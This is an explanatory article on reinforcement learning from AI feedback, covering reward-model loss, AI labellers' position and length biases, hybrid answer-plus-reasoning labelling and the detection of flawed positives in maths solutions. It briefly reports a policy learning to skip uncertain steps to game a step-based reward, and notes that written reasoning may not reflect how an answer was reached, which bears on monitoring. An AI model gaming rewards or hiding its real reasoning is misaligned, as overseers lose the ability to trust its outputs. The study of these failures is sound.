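# Using AI feedback to grade reasoning and order responses for reward models

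## Training a reward model on an AI's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the language model then learns to write outputs that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that another language model makes the comparisons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the term in 2022, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLAIF as a default in the field.

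The obvious reason to use an AI's comparisons is cost. In *HRLAIF*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) paid ¥0.32 for ChatGPT to compare nine outputs for the same prompt, and ¥6.3 for three people to label a single pair. On some tasks, the AI's labels also seem to be about as good as people's. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained summarising models at Google with each kind of label, and human raters preferred the two sets of summaries equally often. But the same kind of AI labelling goes wrong on maths problems, which have a single right answer, unlike summaries.

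A *response* is one complete output of a language model to a prompt. In a school problem from the Tencent paper, Molly pays 25 dollars for a haircut and leaves a 15% tip, and the model has to find her total spending. A response might read "25 × 0.15 = 3.75, and 25 + 3.75 = 28.75." The working is the *chain of thought*, and 28.75 is the final answer. The *AI labeller* is the language model that developers instruct to compare or grade responses. The *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for the response's quality. The *policy* is the language model that developers are trying to improve.

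Training runs in three stages:

1. **Labelling.** Developers collect several responses to each prompt and ask the labeller which of each pair is better. Li and colleagues used nine per prompt: one from the policy, four from similar models and four from other models such as GPT-4. Nine responses make 36 pairs.
2. **Reward-model training.** The reward model learns to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.
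3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Without one, as Lee and colleagues explain, it can drift towards unnatural text that happens to score well.

The labeller has no part in the third stage, so its judgements, right or wrong, affect the policy only through the reward model. Their effect therefore depends on what the reward model learns from each comparison.

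### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Nobody can tell it what the number for a given response ought to be, because the labels are only comparisons. The standard way round this is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write *d* for the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. Then:

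probability of the observed preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

loss = −log(probability) = log(1 + e^(−d))

The loss uses the natural logarithm. The reward model is trained to minimize this loss, shown below for a few values of the gap.

| Gap *d* | Probability of the observed preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

A reward model that scores both responses the same has a gap of 0 and a loss of 0.693. The loss falls to 0.313 when the preferred response scores one point higher and to 0.049 when it scores three points higher, so widening the gap further reduces the loss very little. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, which is 0.5 at a gap of 0, about 0.05 at a gap of 3, and about 0.95 at a gap of −3. Pairs that the reward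 model currently ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training.

The training loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so you can't tell from a score of 6 alone whether a response is correct.

The loss also treats the label as correct. Suppose a short response to Molly's problem gives 28.75 in a single line, while a long one restates the question, explains what a tip is and sets out numbered steps, but gets the multiplication wrong (25 × 0.15 = 3.25) and ends with 28.25. If the reward model already scores the short response three points higher but the labeller prefers the long one, the gap is −3, the loss is 3.049, and training pushes the model strongly to reverse a correct ordering.

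Scattered mistakes like these would do limited damage, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel over thousands of prompts. But when the errors all lean the same way, the reward model learns them as a rule. This worry underlies a rule of thumb in Lambert's book that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias.

### Basic labelling

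The Tencent team began with what they call basic labelling, in which they asked the labeller, GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT), for overall quality scores without first checking the final answer. They took the instruction from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). The labeller is given a question and two responses and told to rate their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It first explains its evaluation, then gives each response one overall score from 1 to 10.

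The explanation comes first because a language model writes from left to right, and a score at the top of the output cannot draw on reasoning further down. An earlier version of the instruction asked for the scores first. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order, ChatGPT's agreement with the majority verdict (win, tie or lose) of three human annotators on 80 questions rose from 44.4% to 52.6%.

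Next, the labeller sees the same two responses in the opposite order. Each response now has two scores, and the one with the higher average wins the comparison. The swap is meant to counter *position bias*, a tendency to favor whichever response appears in a particular position.

In 2023, AI judges' choices often depended on the order in which they saw the responses. Lee and colleagues showed pairs of summaries to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. The largest model did this for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary shown, while the two smaller ones mostly chose the second. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own responses against those of a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. Its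 verdict changed with the order on 66 of 80 questions, even though the instructions told it not to let the order affect its judgement. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of the same 80 comparisons, but on only 4 when it compared Vicuna's responses with those of a clearly weaker model. Position seems to matter most when the responses are close in quality.

Averaging over both orders is a good fix for the simplest form of the problem. Say the labeller thinks the short response to Molly's problem is worth 6 and the long one 7, and adds two points to whatever it reads first:

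| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Short response first | 8 | 7 |
| Long response first | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 8 |

Each response gets the bonus once, so both averages rise by one point and the original difference between them is unchanged. On a scale that stops at 10, the bonus may not cancel exactly, because a response already at 10 can't score any higher. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a more cautious rule, declaring a response the winner only if it won in both orders and otherwise calling a tie. That rule would give a tie here, while averaging gives the long response a win. Averaging gets more labels out of the same data, but some of them are based on small score differences.

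Newer models generally have less position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and measured how far the first position's share of wins departed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and it was still 0.083 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Two of the more biased judges nearly always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated in the same order, so repetition is no substitute for swapping the order of the responses.

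Position bias depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mild bias of 0.041 on the chat questions in that study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favoured the second position when judging summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on the same material. The two studies measure bias differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but anyone using a model as a labeller would be wise to test it on their own task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models and longer reasoning both considerably reduced a related effect, sensitivity to the order of answer options and of information in a prompt.

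### Detail over correctness

In the table above, averaging over both orders removed the position bias, but the wrong response still won. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for something in the response itself, such as its length or its neat numbered steps, because that preference follows the response when the order is swapped.

On problems with a right answer, Li and colleagues' labeller tended to give higher scores to responses that were more detailed and more attractive in style, even when they were wrong. On maths, its choices matched those of human checkers only slightly more often than chance. After training on these labels, the policy won more head-to-head comparisons, but human evaluators found fewer of its responses satisfactory.

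The wording of the instruction probably did not help. It lists accuracy and level of detail among four qualities, which the labeller has to combine into one number with no guidance on what to do when they conflict. That may be fine for an open question about travel or cooking, but in the problem about Molly's haircut, no amount of detail should make up for a wrong total.

GPT-3.5 was also easily swayed by length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list, which added length but no new information. GPT-3.5 judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. By 2026 this weakness had largely disappeared. Across their 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.01 or less between a response's extra length and the verdict. However, they measured length on chat questions, so their result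 doesn't show how much a polished but mistaken solution can still gain from its presentation.

A labeller with no taste for length can still miss a wrong answer. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why theirs did.

An AI labeller may not be able to find the right answer itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models this case mathematically. A judge without access to the correct answer works out its own and checks whether the response agrees. The judge's answer is right with probability *c*, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the other possible answers. Suppose a question has four options. If *c* is 0.7, the judge's answer agrees with a correct response 70% of the time and with a given wrong response 10% of the time, so its verdicts are highly informative. If *c* falls to 0.25, both figures are 25%, so its verdicts give no information about whether a response is correct.

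The second reason is that a labeller able to solve the problem may not do so before scoring. Basic labelling relies on the labeller to work out the answer and check each response against that answer before giving a score. The instruction doesn't spell out those steps, and Li and colleagues found that the labeller struggled to follow them strictly.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues helps to separate the two. They gave GPT-4 two weaker models' responses to ten maths questions, in both orders, which made 20 judgements. With the ordinary instruction, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20. When they told it to solve the problem itself before grading, the failures fell to 6, but it still often copied the mistake from the response it was grading. They then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the responses and put its solution into the grading instruction as a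 reference, which reduced the failures to 3.

GPT-4 wrote the reference solutions itself, so outside knowledge did not cause the drop from 14 to 3. At least in this small sample, most of the failures came from how the model graded, which favors the second explanation. The copied mistakes are also evidence against the assumption, in the mathematical model above, that the judge reaches its own answer independently of the response it is grading.

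The first explanation is stronger for harder problems, where the choice of labeller makes a large difference. Norman and colleagues included JudgeBench, a benchmark whose response pairs are labelled for objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right response about 96% of the time and Qwen 3 8B about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On a benchmark of ordinary chat preferences, the same two models were only four points apart. A labeller that does well on conversation may therefore do poorly on maths.

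Supplying the correct answer from outside deals with both causes, and Li and colleagues' remedy starts there. They call it hybrid labelling, and their method, Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback, is named after it. In the first stage, the labeller checks each response's final answer against a *reference answer*, the known correct answer, which comes from the dataset or from a human annotator. The second stage ranks every right response above every wrong one, however well the wrong one reads. In the third, the labeller orders the right responses by how sound their reasoning steps are. The team left the wrong responses unordered among themselves because they doubted that the labeller could rank them sensibly.

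## What counts as correct reasoning

Hybrid labelling checks the final answer and the reasoning in separate stages because either can fail without the other. *Final-answer correctness* means that the final answer matches the reference answer. *Process correctness* means that the steps of the reasoning are valid. Molly's problem, a 25-dollar haircut with a 15% tip, can produce all four combinations:

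| Final answer | Steps | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | "25 × 0.15 = 3.75. 25 + 3.75 = 28.75." |
| Right | Invalid | "To work out a tip, divide the percentage by 4. 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75. 25 + 3.75 = 28.75." |
| Wrong | Valid | "25 × 0.15 = 3.75. The answer is 3.75." |
| Wrong | Invalid | "25 × 0.15 = 3.25. 25 + 3.25 = 28.25." |

Dividing the percentage by 4 works here only because 25 is a quarter of 100. For a 40-dollar haircut, the same rule still gives a tip of 3.75, but the right tip is 6. A check on the final answer scores both this response and the sound one above it as correct, so a policy trained on that check alone gets the same reward for using a rule that fails on almost every other bill.

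The response that stops at 3.75 calculates correctly but gives the tip when the question asks for the total. If "the answer is 3.75" counts as a step, then the response contains an invalid step, and a wrong answer with valid steps becomes nearly impossible, since valid steps from true premises can't end in a false conclusion. The combination is rare in practice. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematics look for errors in solutions written by language models. In under 1% of cases, they accepted every step of a solution whose final answer disagreed with the reference.

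A wrong answer is strong evidence that at least one step is bad, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that every step is good.

### Flawed positives

A response with the right final answer and at least one invalid step is a *flawed positive*. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, a paper from Soochow University and the Chinese company ByteDance, give a formal definition. Let a response have steps x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and final answer â, and let a* be the reference answer. The response is a flawed positive if

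â = a*, and xₜ is logically invalid for at least one t from 1 to n.

Under the formula, one bad step in fifty makes the reasoning incorrect, even if that step is harmless. The formula doesn't define "logically invalid", and the definition matters a lot.

ProcessBench has a fuller account. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to look for four kinds of error:

- **Mathematical:** a wrong calculation, a bad piece of algebra or a misapplied formula.
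- **Logical:** an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption.
- **Conceptual:** a misunderstanding of the problem or of a mathematical idea.
- **Completeness:** a missing condition or justification that the solution needs in order to be valid.

They also encouraged annotators to go beyond the list and use their own expertise. They did not ask annotators to record the type of each error, because they thought the categories were too hard to apply consistently. Completeness errors are awkward because a response can have one even when every sentence in it is true.

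### Why labels stop at the first error

It would seem natural to mark each step right or wrong on its own. The trouble starts after the first mistake. Here is the last response from the table, written out in full:

| Step | Judged on its own | Judged with everything before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 15% is 0.15. | Valid | No error yet |
| 2. 25 × 0.15 = 3.25. | Invalid | Contains an error |
| 3. 25 + 3.25 = 28.25. | Unclear | Contains an error |
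| 4. Molly spends 28.25 dollars. | Unclear | Contains an error |

Given a tip of 3.25, addition is the right operation in step 3 and is done correctly, but the result is not what Molly owes. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Step 4 follows from step 3 but is false, so one careful annotator might well mark it wrong while another accepts it. Jia and colleagues call the correctness of individual steps after an error "ill-defined".

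Their way out is to label *prefixes* instead. A prefix is the question together with the response up to some step. Write yₜ = 0 if the prefix ending at step t contains no error, and yₜ = 1 if it does. Adding more steps can't remove an error that is already there, so

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ.

The labels for the response above are 0, 1, 1, 1. The whole response gets the largest label, so a single bad step makes it incorrect. Jia and colleagues compare this to a chain being as strong as its weakest link.

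Prefix labels can switch only once, from 0 to 1, so the position of the *first error*, if there is one, determines all of them. With six steps, separate verdicts on each step could form 64 patterns, but prefix labels allow only seven, one for a first error at each step and one for no error. An annotator can stop reading at the first mistake and doesn't have to judge the later steps.

A model trained on these labels can also ignore the steps after the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual calculation. The probability that the first error is at step t is the probability that step t is wrong, multiplied by the probabilities that each earlier step is right. If a model gives step 1 above a 90% chance of being right and step 2 an 80% chance of being wrong, the probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.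 Steps 3 and 4 don't affect the result. First-error labelling was still in use in September 2026, when *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treated a prefix as valid if the model's score for it was at least 0.5, and took the first step where the score fell below that as the first error.

The drawback of a first-error label is that it leaves out everything after that error. A response that makes an error in step 2 and then reasons carefully gets the same label as one that makes an error in step 2 and then writes nonsense.

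Gadetsky and colleagues note that some researchers use a rival standard for a good step, scoring a partial response by the probability that it will eventually reach the right answer. To estimate this probability, they have a model complete the partial response many times and take the fraction of completions that end in the right answer, so nobody has to read the steps.

A step's chance of leading to the right answer is a different property from its validity. After "divide the percentage by 4", almost any model will go on to get the right answer, 28.75, so the partial response scores close to 1 even though the rule is false. A valid but unhelpful step can score badly if the model tends to go wrong afterwards. Jia and colleagues object that such a score is a poor guide to where the error is, because it depends on what comes after the step and on which model completes the response. The problem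 is worse for grading finished responses. Once a response has reached the right answer, its chance of success is 1 whatever the steps look like, so by this standard there are no flawed positives.

### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a simple arithmetic slip but harder to apply to the responses below, which all end in the right answer. The third column applies the formula from FAPO as written, and the last column gives the chance, partway through the response, of eventually getting 28.75.

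| Case | Response | Flawed positive? | Chance of success partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | "25 × 0.15 = 3.25. No, it is 3.75. 25 + 3.75 = 28.75." | Yes | Depends on how often the model catches its slips |
| Errors that cancel | "25 × 0.15 = 3.25. 25 + 3.25 = 28.75." | Yes | Low after the first error, 1 after the second |
| Skipped step | "Molly spends 28.75." | Only if a missing justification counts | No partway point |
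| False but unused remark | "25 is a prime number. 25 × 0.15 = 3.75. 25 + 3.75 = 28.75." | Yes, if the remark counts as a step | High throughout |
| Guessed option | "The tip is between 3 and 4 dollars, so of the four options it must be 28.75." | Depends on the other options | High if the options are few |

Under a literal reading of the formula, a response that makes a mistake and then fixes it is incorrect, because the wrong step is still in the text. Prefix labels lead to the same result, since every later prefix still contains the error. This seems too harsh, because the solution is complete and valid without the withdrawn step, and most people would want a model to check its own work. Jia and colleagues limit their main definition to reasoning without self-correction and treat backtracking separately. Ding and colleagues suggest that a response could count as flawed when its success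 depends heavily on long stretches of self-correction, partly because these are inefficient when the model can solve the problem directly.

I would be a mistake to excuse every response that admits to an error, though.

Ding and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.3 70B has to find a number *k* from a cubic equation. It writes 24*k* where the equation should have 12*k*, then tries *k* = 5, which doesn't fit. It writes several times that it must have made a mistake, never finds it, and answers 5 anyway, which is correct. A correction should count only if it replaces the faulty step with a valid one.

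When a response makes an error in its first step and a second error cancels it, the response is flawed from the first step under every definition based on validity. Scoring steps by the chance of success gives an odd result, because the second error raises that chance and so looks like an excellent step.

Wrong steps can also reach a right answer by coincidence. In another example from FAPO, Alice chooses a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite non-empty set whose largest element is one of Alice's numbers. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the problem asks for the sum of Alice's numbers. Her numbers are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which add up to 55. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used a wrong formula for the number of sets and chose the numbers from 1 to 10, which also add up to 55 but don't give 2,024 sets even by the model's own working.

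"Molly spends 28.75" skips steps but contains nothing false, so on a narrow reading it contains nothing invalid. Under the ProcessBench guidelines, it has a completeness error if the missing working was necessary. How much working is necessary depends on the problem and the reader. Few people would object to "25 × 1.15 = 28.75" as a whole solution.

On harder problems, the missing justification can be most of the solution. Ding and colleagues describe a response to a problem about pairs of quadratic equations with a shared root. The response assumes that the root is 1 because this simplifies the algebra, and it reaches the right answer. The root does have to be 1, but the response doesn't show why. Ding and colleagues count the response as flawed, so in practice their standard covers more than false statements. A labeller that looked only for false statements would accept it, and would favour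 responses that leave out whatever they can't justify. Ding and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried rewarding a policy for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The policy learned to skip uncertain steps.

**False but unused remarks.** Suppose a solution includes the false remark that 25 is prime, but nothing else in the solution depends on it. By Jia and colleagues' definition, the remark is an error because it is false, so every prefix that includes it contains an error. A more forgiving test is to delete the remark and check whether the argument still works, which it does here. The forgiving test seems better to me for ranking responses, as long as the remark still counts against the response when two solutions are otherwise equal.

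Suppose the options are 20.00, 28.75, 35.00 and 50.00. The estimate in the table then justifies the choice, because only one option fits. If 28.25 is also an option, the same estimate no longer justifies the choice, and the response has a logical gap. A judge can easily miss this gap if it doesn't check the explanation against every option.

A model might also guess and then write out a flawless calculation, which would pass any test based on the text. Written steps are not necessarily the computation that produced the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

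### How common flawed positives are

Published estimates of the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning range from almost none to more than half. At the low end, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang, et al., 2026) found that the correctness of the answer and the reasoning almost never differed on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The same study found frequent mismatches when models had to choose the better of two responses.

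| Study | Task | Judge of the reasoning | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K (school maths) | Human experts | 3.5% |
| | MATH (competition maths) | Human experts | 18.8% |
| | OlympiadBench | Human experts | 32.2% |
| | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Human experts | 51.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | DAPO-Math | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Qwen3-32B | 15.5% |
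| | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Qwen3-32B | 10.9% |
| | GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | Qwen3-32B | 45.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Extremely low |
| | Choosing between two responses | Gemini 2.5 Pro, using human critiques | 26–44% for three named models |

Difficulty explains much of the variation in flawed reasoning. The ProcessBench solutions came from twelve Qwen and Llama models, and for all of them the flawed share was higher on harder problems. What counts as hard depends on the model. When Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them, flawed positives were most common among the problems it rarely got right. But difficulty can't explain all of the variation, because the AIME is a hard competition and its rates are lower than the rate for MATH.

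**The number of possible answers** also matters, and this is how Wang and colleagues explain their own results. A maths problem has a huge range of possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom hits the right one. A choice between two responses has only two. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer with probability *s*, and otherwise guesses among *k* equally likely answers. Then

flawed share of right answers = ((1 − *s*)/*k*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

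If *s* is 0.6, the flawed share is 25% with two possible answers, 14% with four and less than 0.1% with a thousand.

Results from Ding and colleagues' baseline 32B model give a rough test of whether guessing explains right answers with flawed reasoning. The model got 51.0% of GPQA-Diamond questions right. With four options per question, pure guessing would make about 32% of those right answers flawed, compared with the 45.7% that the judge found, so guessing could account for most of the flaws. On AIME 2024 the model got 38.9% right. Answers there are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would produce a flawed share below 0.2%, but the judge found 15.5%. People who checked 20 right answers from each test by hand found 4 flawed on AIME 2024 and 10 on GPQA-Diamond. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with the judge's. Most flawed positives in competition maths therefore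 can't be blind guesses. The printed examples suggest they are arguments with a gap or a slip that still lead to the right number, or to something close enough for the model to guess the rest.

The results on MATH still conflict. Human experts found flaws in the reasoning behind 18.8% of right answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found hardly any. Both sets of problems come from MATH, so neither difficulty nor the number of possible answers can explain the gap.

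Differences between the models are one possible explanation. The solutions in ProcessBench date from 2024 or earlier, while the models Wang and colleagues name are from 2025, and better models probably make fewer mistakes on problems of this level. But no model in ProcessBench had a notably higher share of flawed solutions than the others, which is a little surprising if the model matters so much.

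**The strictness of the judge** is the other possible explanation. The experts in ProcessBench had reference solutions to help them, but they were told to check each solution step by step and find the earliest error. Gemini compared each response with a reference solution and assessed whether the process was valid. A judge working that way may pass a response that takes roughly the right approach but omits a justification. Wang and colleagues publish several of their prompts but not the one for this check, so it is hard to know how strict the check was.

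A judge's strictness alone can greatly change how many responses it flags. On a set of human-labeled responses with correct final answers, Ding and colleagues' figures imply that the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged about 41% more responses than people had, and Qwen3-32B about 7% more. Models that flagged too many often did so over minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. If the 20–40% range for DAPO-Math is too high, an over-strict judge is therefore probably not the main reason.

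Even experts don't always agree on whether reasoning is correct. Each ProcessBench solution began with three annotators, and more joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because five annotators still hadn't produced three matching answers. Among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of those without an error but only 47.8% of those with one. The published rates of flawed solutions therefore cover only cases that experts could settle, and the true rate could be higher if the discarded solutions mostly had subtle flaws.

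The figures for choosing between two responses need to be read separately because "flawed" means something different there. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the model's critique, which explains its choice, matched one written by a person. In one of their examples, a model correctly prefers one account of the French Revolution, but for a bad reason. It cites better structure and calls the other account factually correct, although that account contains historical errors according to the human critique. However, a critique could also score poorly by making a sound point that the person didn't mention, so some of the 26–44% may not be errors.

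An AI labeller comparing two responses has only two possible answers, so its verdicts can be right more often than its reasons are. Grading the reasoning is also more useful on some problems than on others. Suppose five of the nine responses to a prompt have the right answer, and flaws occur independently. Checking for flaws can separate those five only if some are flawed and some are sound. The chance of that is 16% at the GSM8K rate and 94% at the Omni-MATH rate. The real chances are probably lower, because responses to the same prompt tend to share their mistakes. On school arithmetic like Molly's problem, the labeller will usually find little difference in validity between responses with the right answer.

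## How an AI labeller is told to grade the steps

HRLAIF's instructions for grading reasoning are short, and Li and colleagues print most of them in an appendix. They wrote new instructions for multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and kept basic labelling for open questions, summaries and most other tasks.

### Multiple-choice questions

The labeller first reads a single response and reports which option the response gives, if any, without explaining. The printed prompt has no slot for the question. Ordinary code then compares the reported letter with the answer key. The labeller therefore doesn't need to know which option is right, which helps because GPT-3.5 was bad at working out right answers.

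A second prompt covers the reasoning of the responses that chose the right option. Li and colleagues describe this prompt but don't print it. It resembles the basic labelling instruction, except that the labeller has to check whether the reasoning is true and relevant to the question. If the wording is close to the original, it may still list level of detail as a quality to reward. The labeller could then rate a long-winded response above a short, sound one, but it could no longer rate a wrong answer above a right one.

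### The mathematics prompt

Final answers in mathematics are harder to compare with code, because "28.75", "$28.75" and "28 dollars and 75 cents" are all the same answer. Li and colleagues gave the whole job to the labeller in one prompt, which contains the question, the reference answer and two responses. It opens with the principle that a good answer needs correct intermediate steps as well as a correct result. The labeller then has two things to do:

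1. Compare each final result with the reference answer and give each response a base score from 1 to 10.
2. Look for errors in the working and "deduct 3 points if there are errors".

The AI labeller writes out its thinking before giving the two final scores. The extra work is cheap, as hybrid labelling cost ¥0.35 for a prompt with nine responses, compared with ¥0.32 for basic labelling.

In the earlier example of Molly's haircut, the reference answer is 28.75. One response calculates the tip correctly, and the other divides the percentage by 4. Both reach the reference answer, so the labeller might give each a base score of 10. The second response then loses 3 points for its false rule, so the first scores higher, 10 to 7.

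Other responses to the same problem are harder to score:

| Response | Base score | Deduction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid working, 28.75 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Divides the percentage by 4, 28.75 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| "Molly spends 28.75", no working | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Multiplies wrongly, 28.25 | Unclear | 3, or 0 if the base score already covers the slip | Unclear |

The prompt doesn't fix the base score at 10 for a right result or 1 for a wrong one. An answer of 28.25 is only 50 cents off, so a lenient labeller might give it 8. If the labeller then deducts nothing more for the slip because the base score already reflects it, the wrong response keeps its 8 and outranks the flawed response with the right answer. Code prevents this in the multiple-choice procedure, but in mathematics, whether right responses rank above wrong ones depends on the numbers the labeller chooses. Fixed base scores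 of, say, 10 for a right result and 5 for a wrong one would solve the problem, since a right response could never fall below 7.

The prompt also doesn't define "errors". A response loses 3 points for a false rule, and the same for a copying slip that affects nothing else. The number of errors probably doesn't matter either, because the prompt is most naturally read as asking for a single deduction. If a labeller instead took off 3 points per error, a response with four errors would score −2, which is outside the scale. The prompt gives no guidance on slips that the response later corrects, false remarks that it never uses, or missing justifications.

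A response with no working has no errors in its working, so it ties with a full solution. When Li and colleagues gave Molly's problem to their model before reinforcement learning, it stated only the final cost. After training on either kind of label, the model also explained that the tip was 25 × 0.15 = 3.75, and human evaluators preferred the explained versions. A labeller following the two steps strictly would score these responses equally. It could reward the explanation only by raising the base score, which would also let it reward detail for its own sake.

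### What the accuracy figures measure

To check the labels, Li and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from each main category and compared the labeller's choices with people's.

| Category | Basic labelling | Hybrid labelling | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% | 34.08 |
| Mathematics | 55.55% | 80.0% | 24.45 |
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% | None, same method |
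| Others | 56.60% | 56.60% | None, same method |
| All | 58.60% | 68.35% | 9.75 |

The paper's text wrongly gives the 34.08-point gain to mathematics. It belongs to multiple choice.

These are big improvements, and on multiple choice the basic labels were no better than chance. But each percentage combines two kinds of pair. When only one response is right, the reference answer decides the comparison. The step grades matter only when both responses are right. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the two kinds, or how many of each there were.

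Suppose that 60% of the labelled pairs set a right response against a wrong one, and that the labeller got all of those correct. The 60% is an assumption. If *a* is the accuracy on the remaining pairs, then for multiple choice

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × *a* = 0.8221, so *a* ≈ 0.56.

The same calculation for mathematics gives exactly 0.50, which is what guessing would achieve. The result is sensitive to the assumed share:

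| Assumed share of right-against-wrong pairs | Accuracy among right responses, multiple choice | Accuracy among right responses, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 67% |
| 50% | 64% | 60% |
| 60% | 56% | 50% |
| 70% | 41% | 33% |

Sixty per cent is a reasonable guess for the share of right-against-wrong pairs. If five of a prompt's nine responses are right, there are 20 such pairs and 10 pairs of right responses, so the share is 67%. It is 55% with six right responses and 40% with seven. Ties between right responses would raise the share, because the accuracy figures leave ties out. But the labeller probably made some mistakes on right-against-wrong pairs in mathematics, where it compared the results itself. If so, it did better on the remaining pairs than the table suggests.

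We can also estimate what the answer check would achieve alone by keeping the 60% and assuming that, when both responses are right, the labeller does only as well as basic labelling did overall. The total would be 79% for multiple choice and 82% for mathematics, compared with the 82% and 80% that Li and colleagues measured. So the answer check could account for nearly all of the improvement. The step grades may still be good, but testing them would require a sample of pairs in which both responses are right.

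The accuracy figures are also harder to compare because they count only wins and losses, not ties. A count out of 500 always gives a multiple of 0.2%, so a figure like 82.21% must come from fewer than 500 pairs. Leaving out ties raises measured accuracy if the labeller tends to call a tie when a pair is hard. For example, a labeller that is right on 90% of 60 easy pairs and 55% of 40 hard ones has an overall accuracy of 76%. If it now calls 30 of the hard pairs ties, its accuracy on the other 70 pairs is 85%, though it hasn't become any better at judging responses.

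Hybrid labelling treats any two wrong responses as tied, while basic labelling usually has to choose the better one. The two columns of accuracy figures therefore cover different pairs, with the hybrid column leaving out the pairs that Li and colleagues thought their labeller couldn't rank sensibly. Some of the measured gain may come from leaving those pairs out.

Leaving out ties is sensible if the aim is to measure how clean the training data is, because tied pairs add nothing to the reward model's loss. To judge the labeller itself, readers would also need to know what proportion of pairs it labelled without a tie, and the paper doesn't give that figure.

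### Asking for the first error

A more precise instruction is to find the first error in the reasoning. Ding and colleagues use it in FAPO to detect flawed positives, which are responses that reach the right answer through at least one invalid step. Their prompt contains the problem, the reference answer, and the solution, which is split into paragraphs numbered from 0. The labeller reviews the paragraphs in order and returns the number of the first one with an error, or −1 if it finds none.

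For the response that divides the percentage by 4, the correct output is 0, which a person can check quickly by reading paragraph 0. A score of 7 wouldn't show what was wrong. A judge that guesses will also seldom pick the right paragraph out of ten, though it would often be right if it only had to say whether the solution is flawed.

The reference answer doesn't help much at this stage, because every response with the right answer matches it. A full worked solution would give the judge something to compare the steps with. In Zheng and colleagues' small experiment with GPT-4, described earlier, a worked solution greatly reduced grading failures, although the judge there also had to work out which answers were right. However, a judge may mark down a valid method because it differs from the worked solution. For example, "25 × 1.15 = 28.75" has no step in common with a solution that calculates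 the tip first.

#### Training a judge

Qwen3-32B was good at finding flawed positives but too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to find them. They collected responses from Llama and Qwen models to a set of maths questions and kept those with the right final answer. Qwen3-32B then looked for the first error in each response three times, and they kept the response for training only if all three results agreed.

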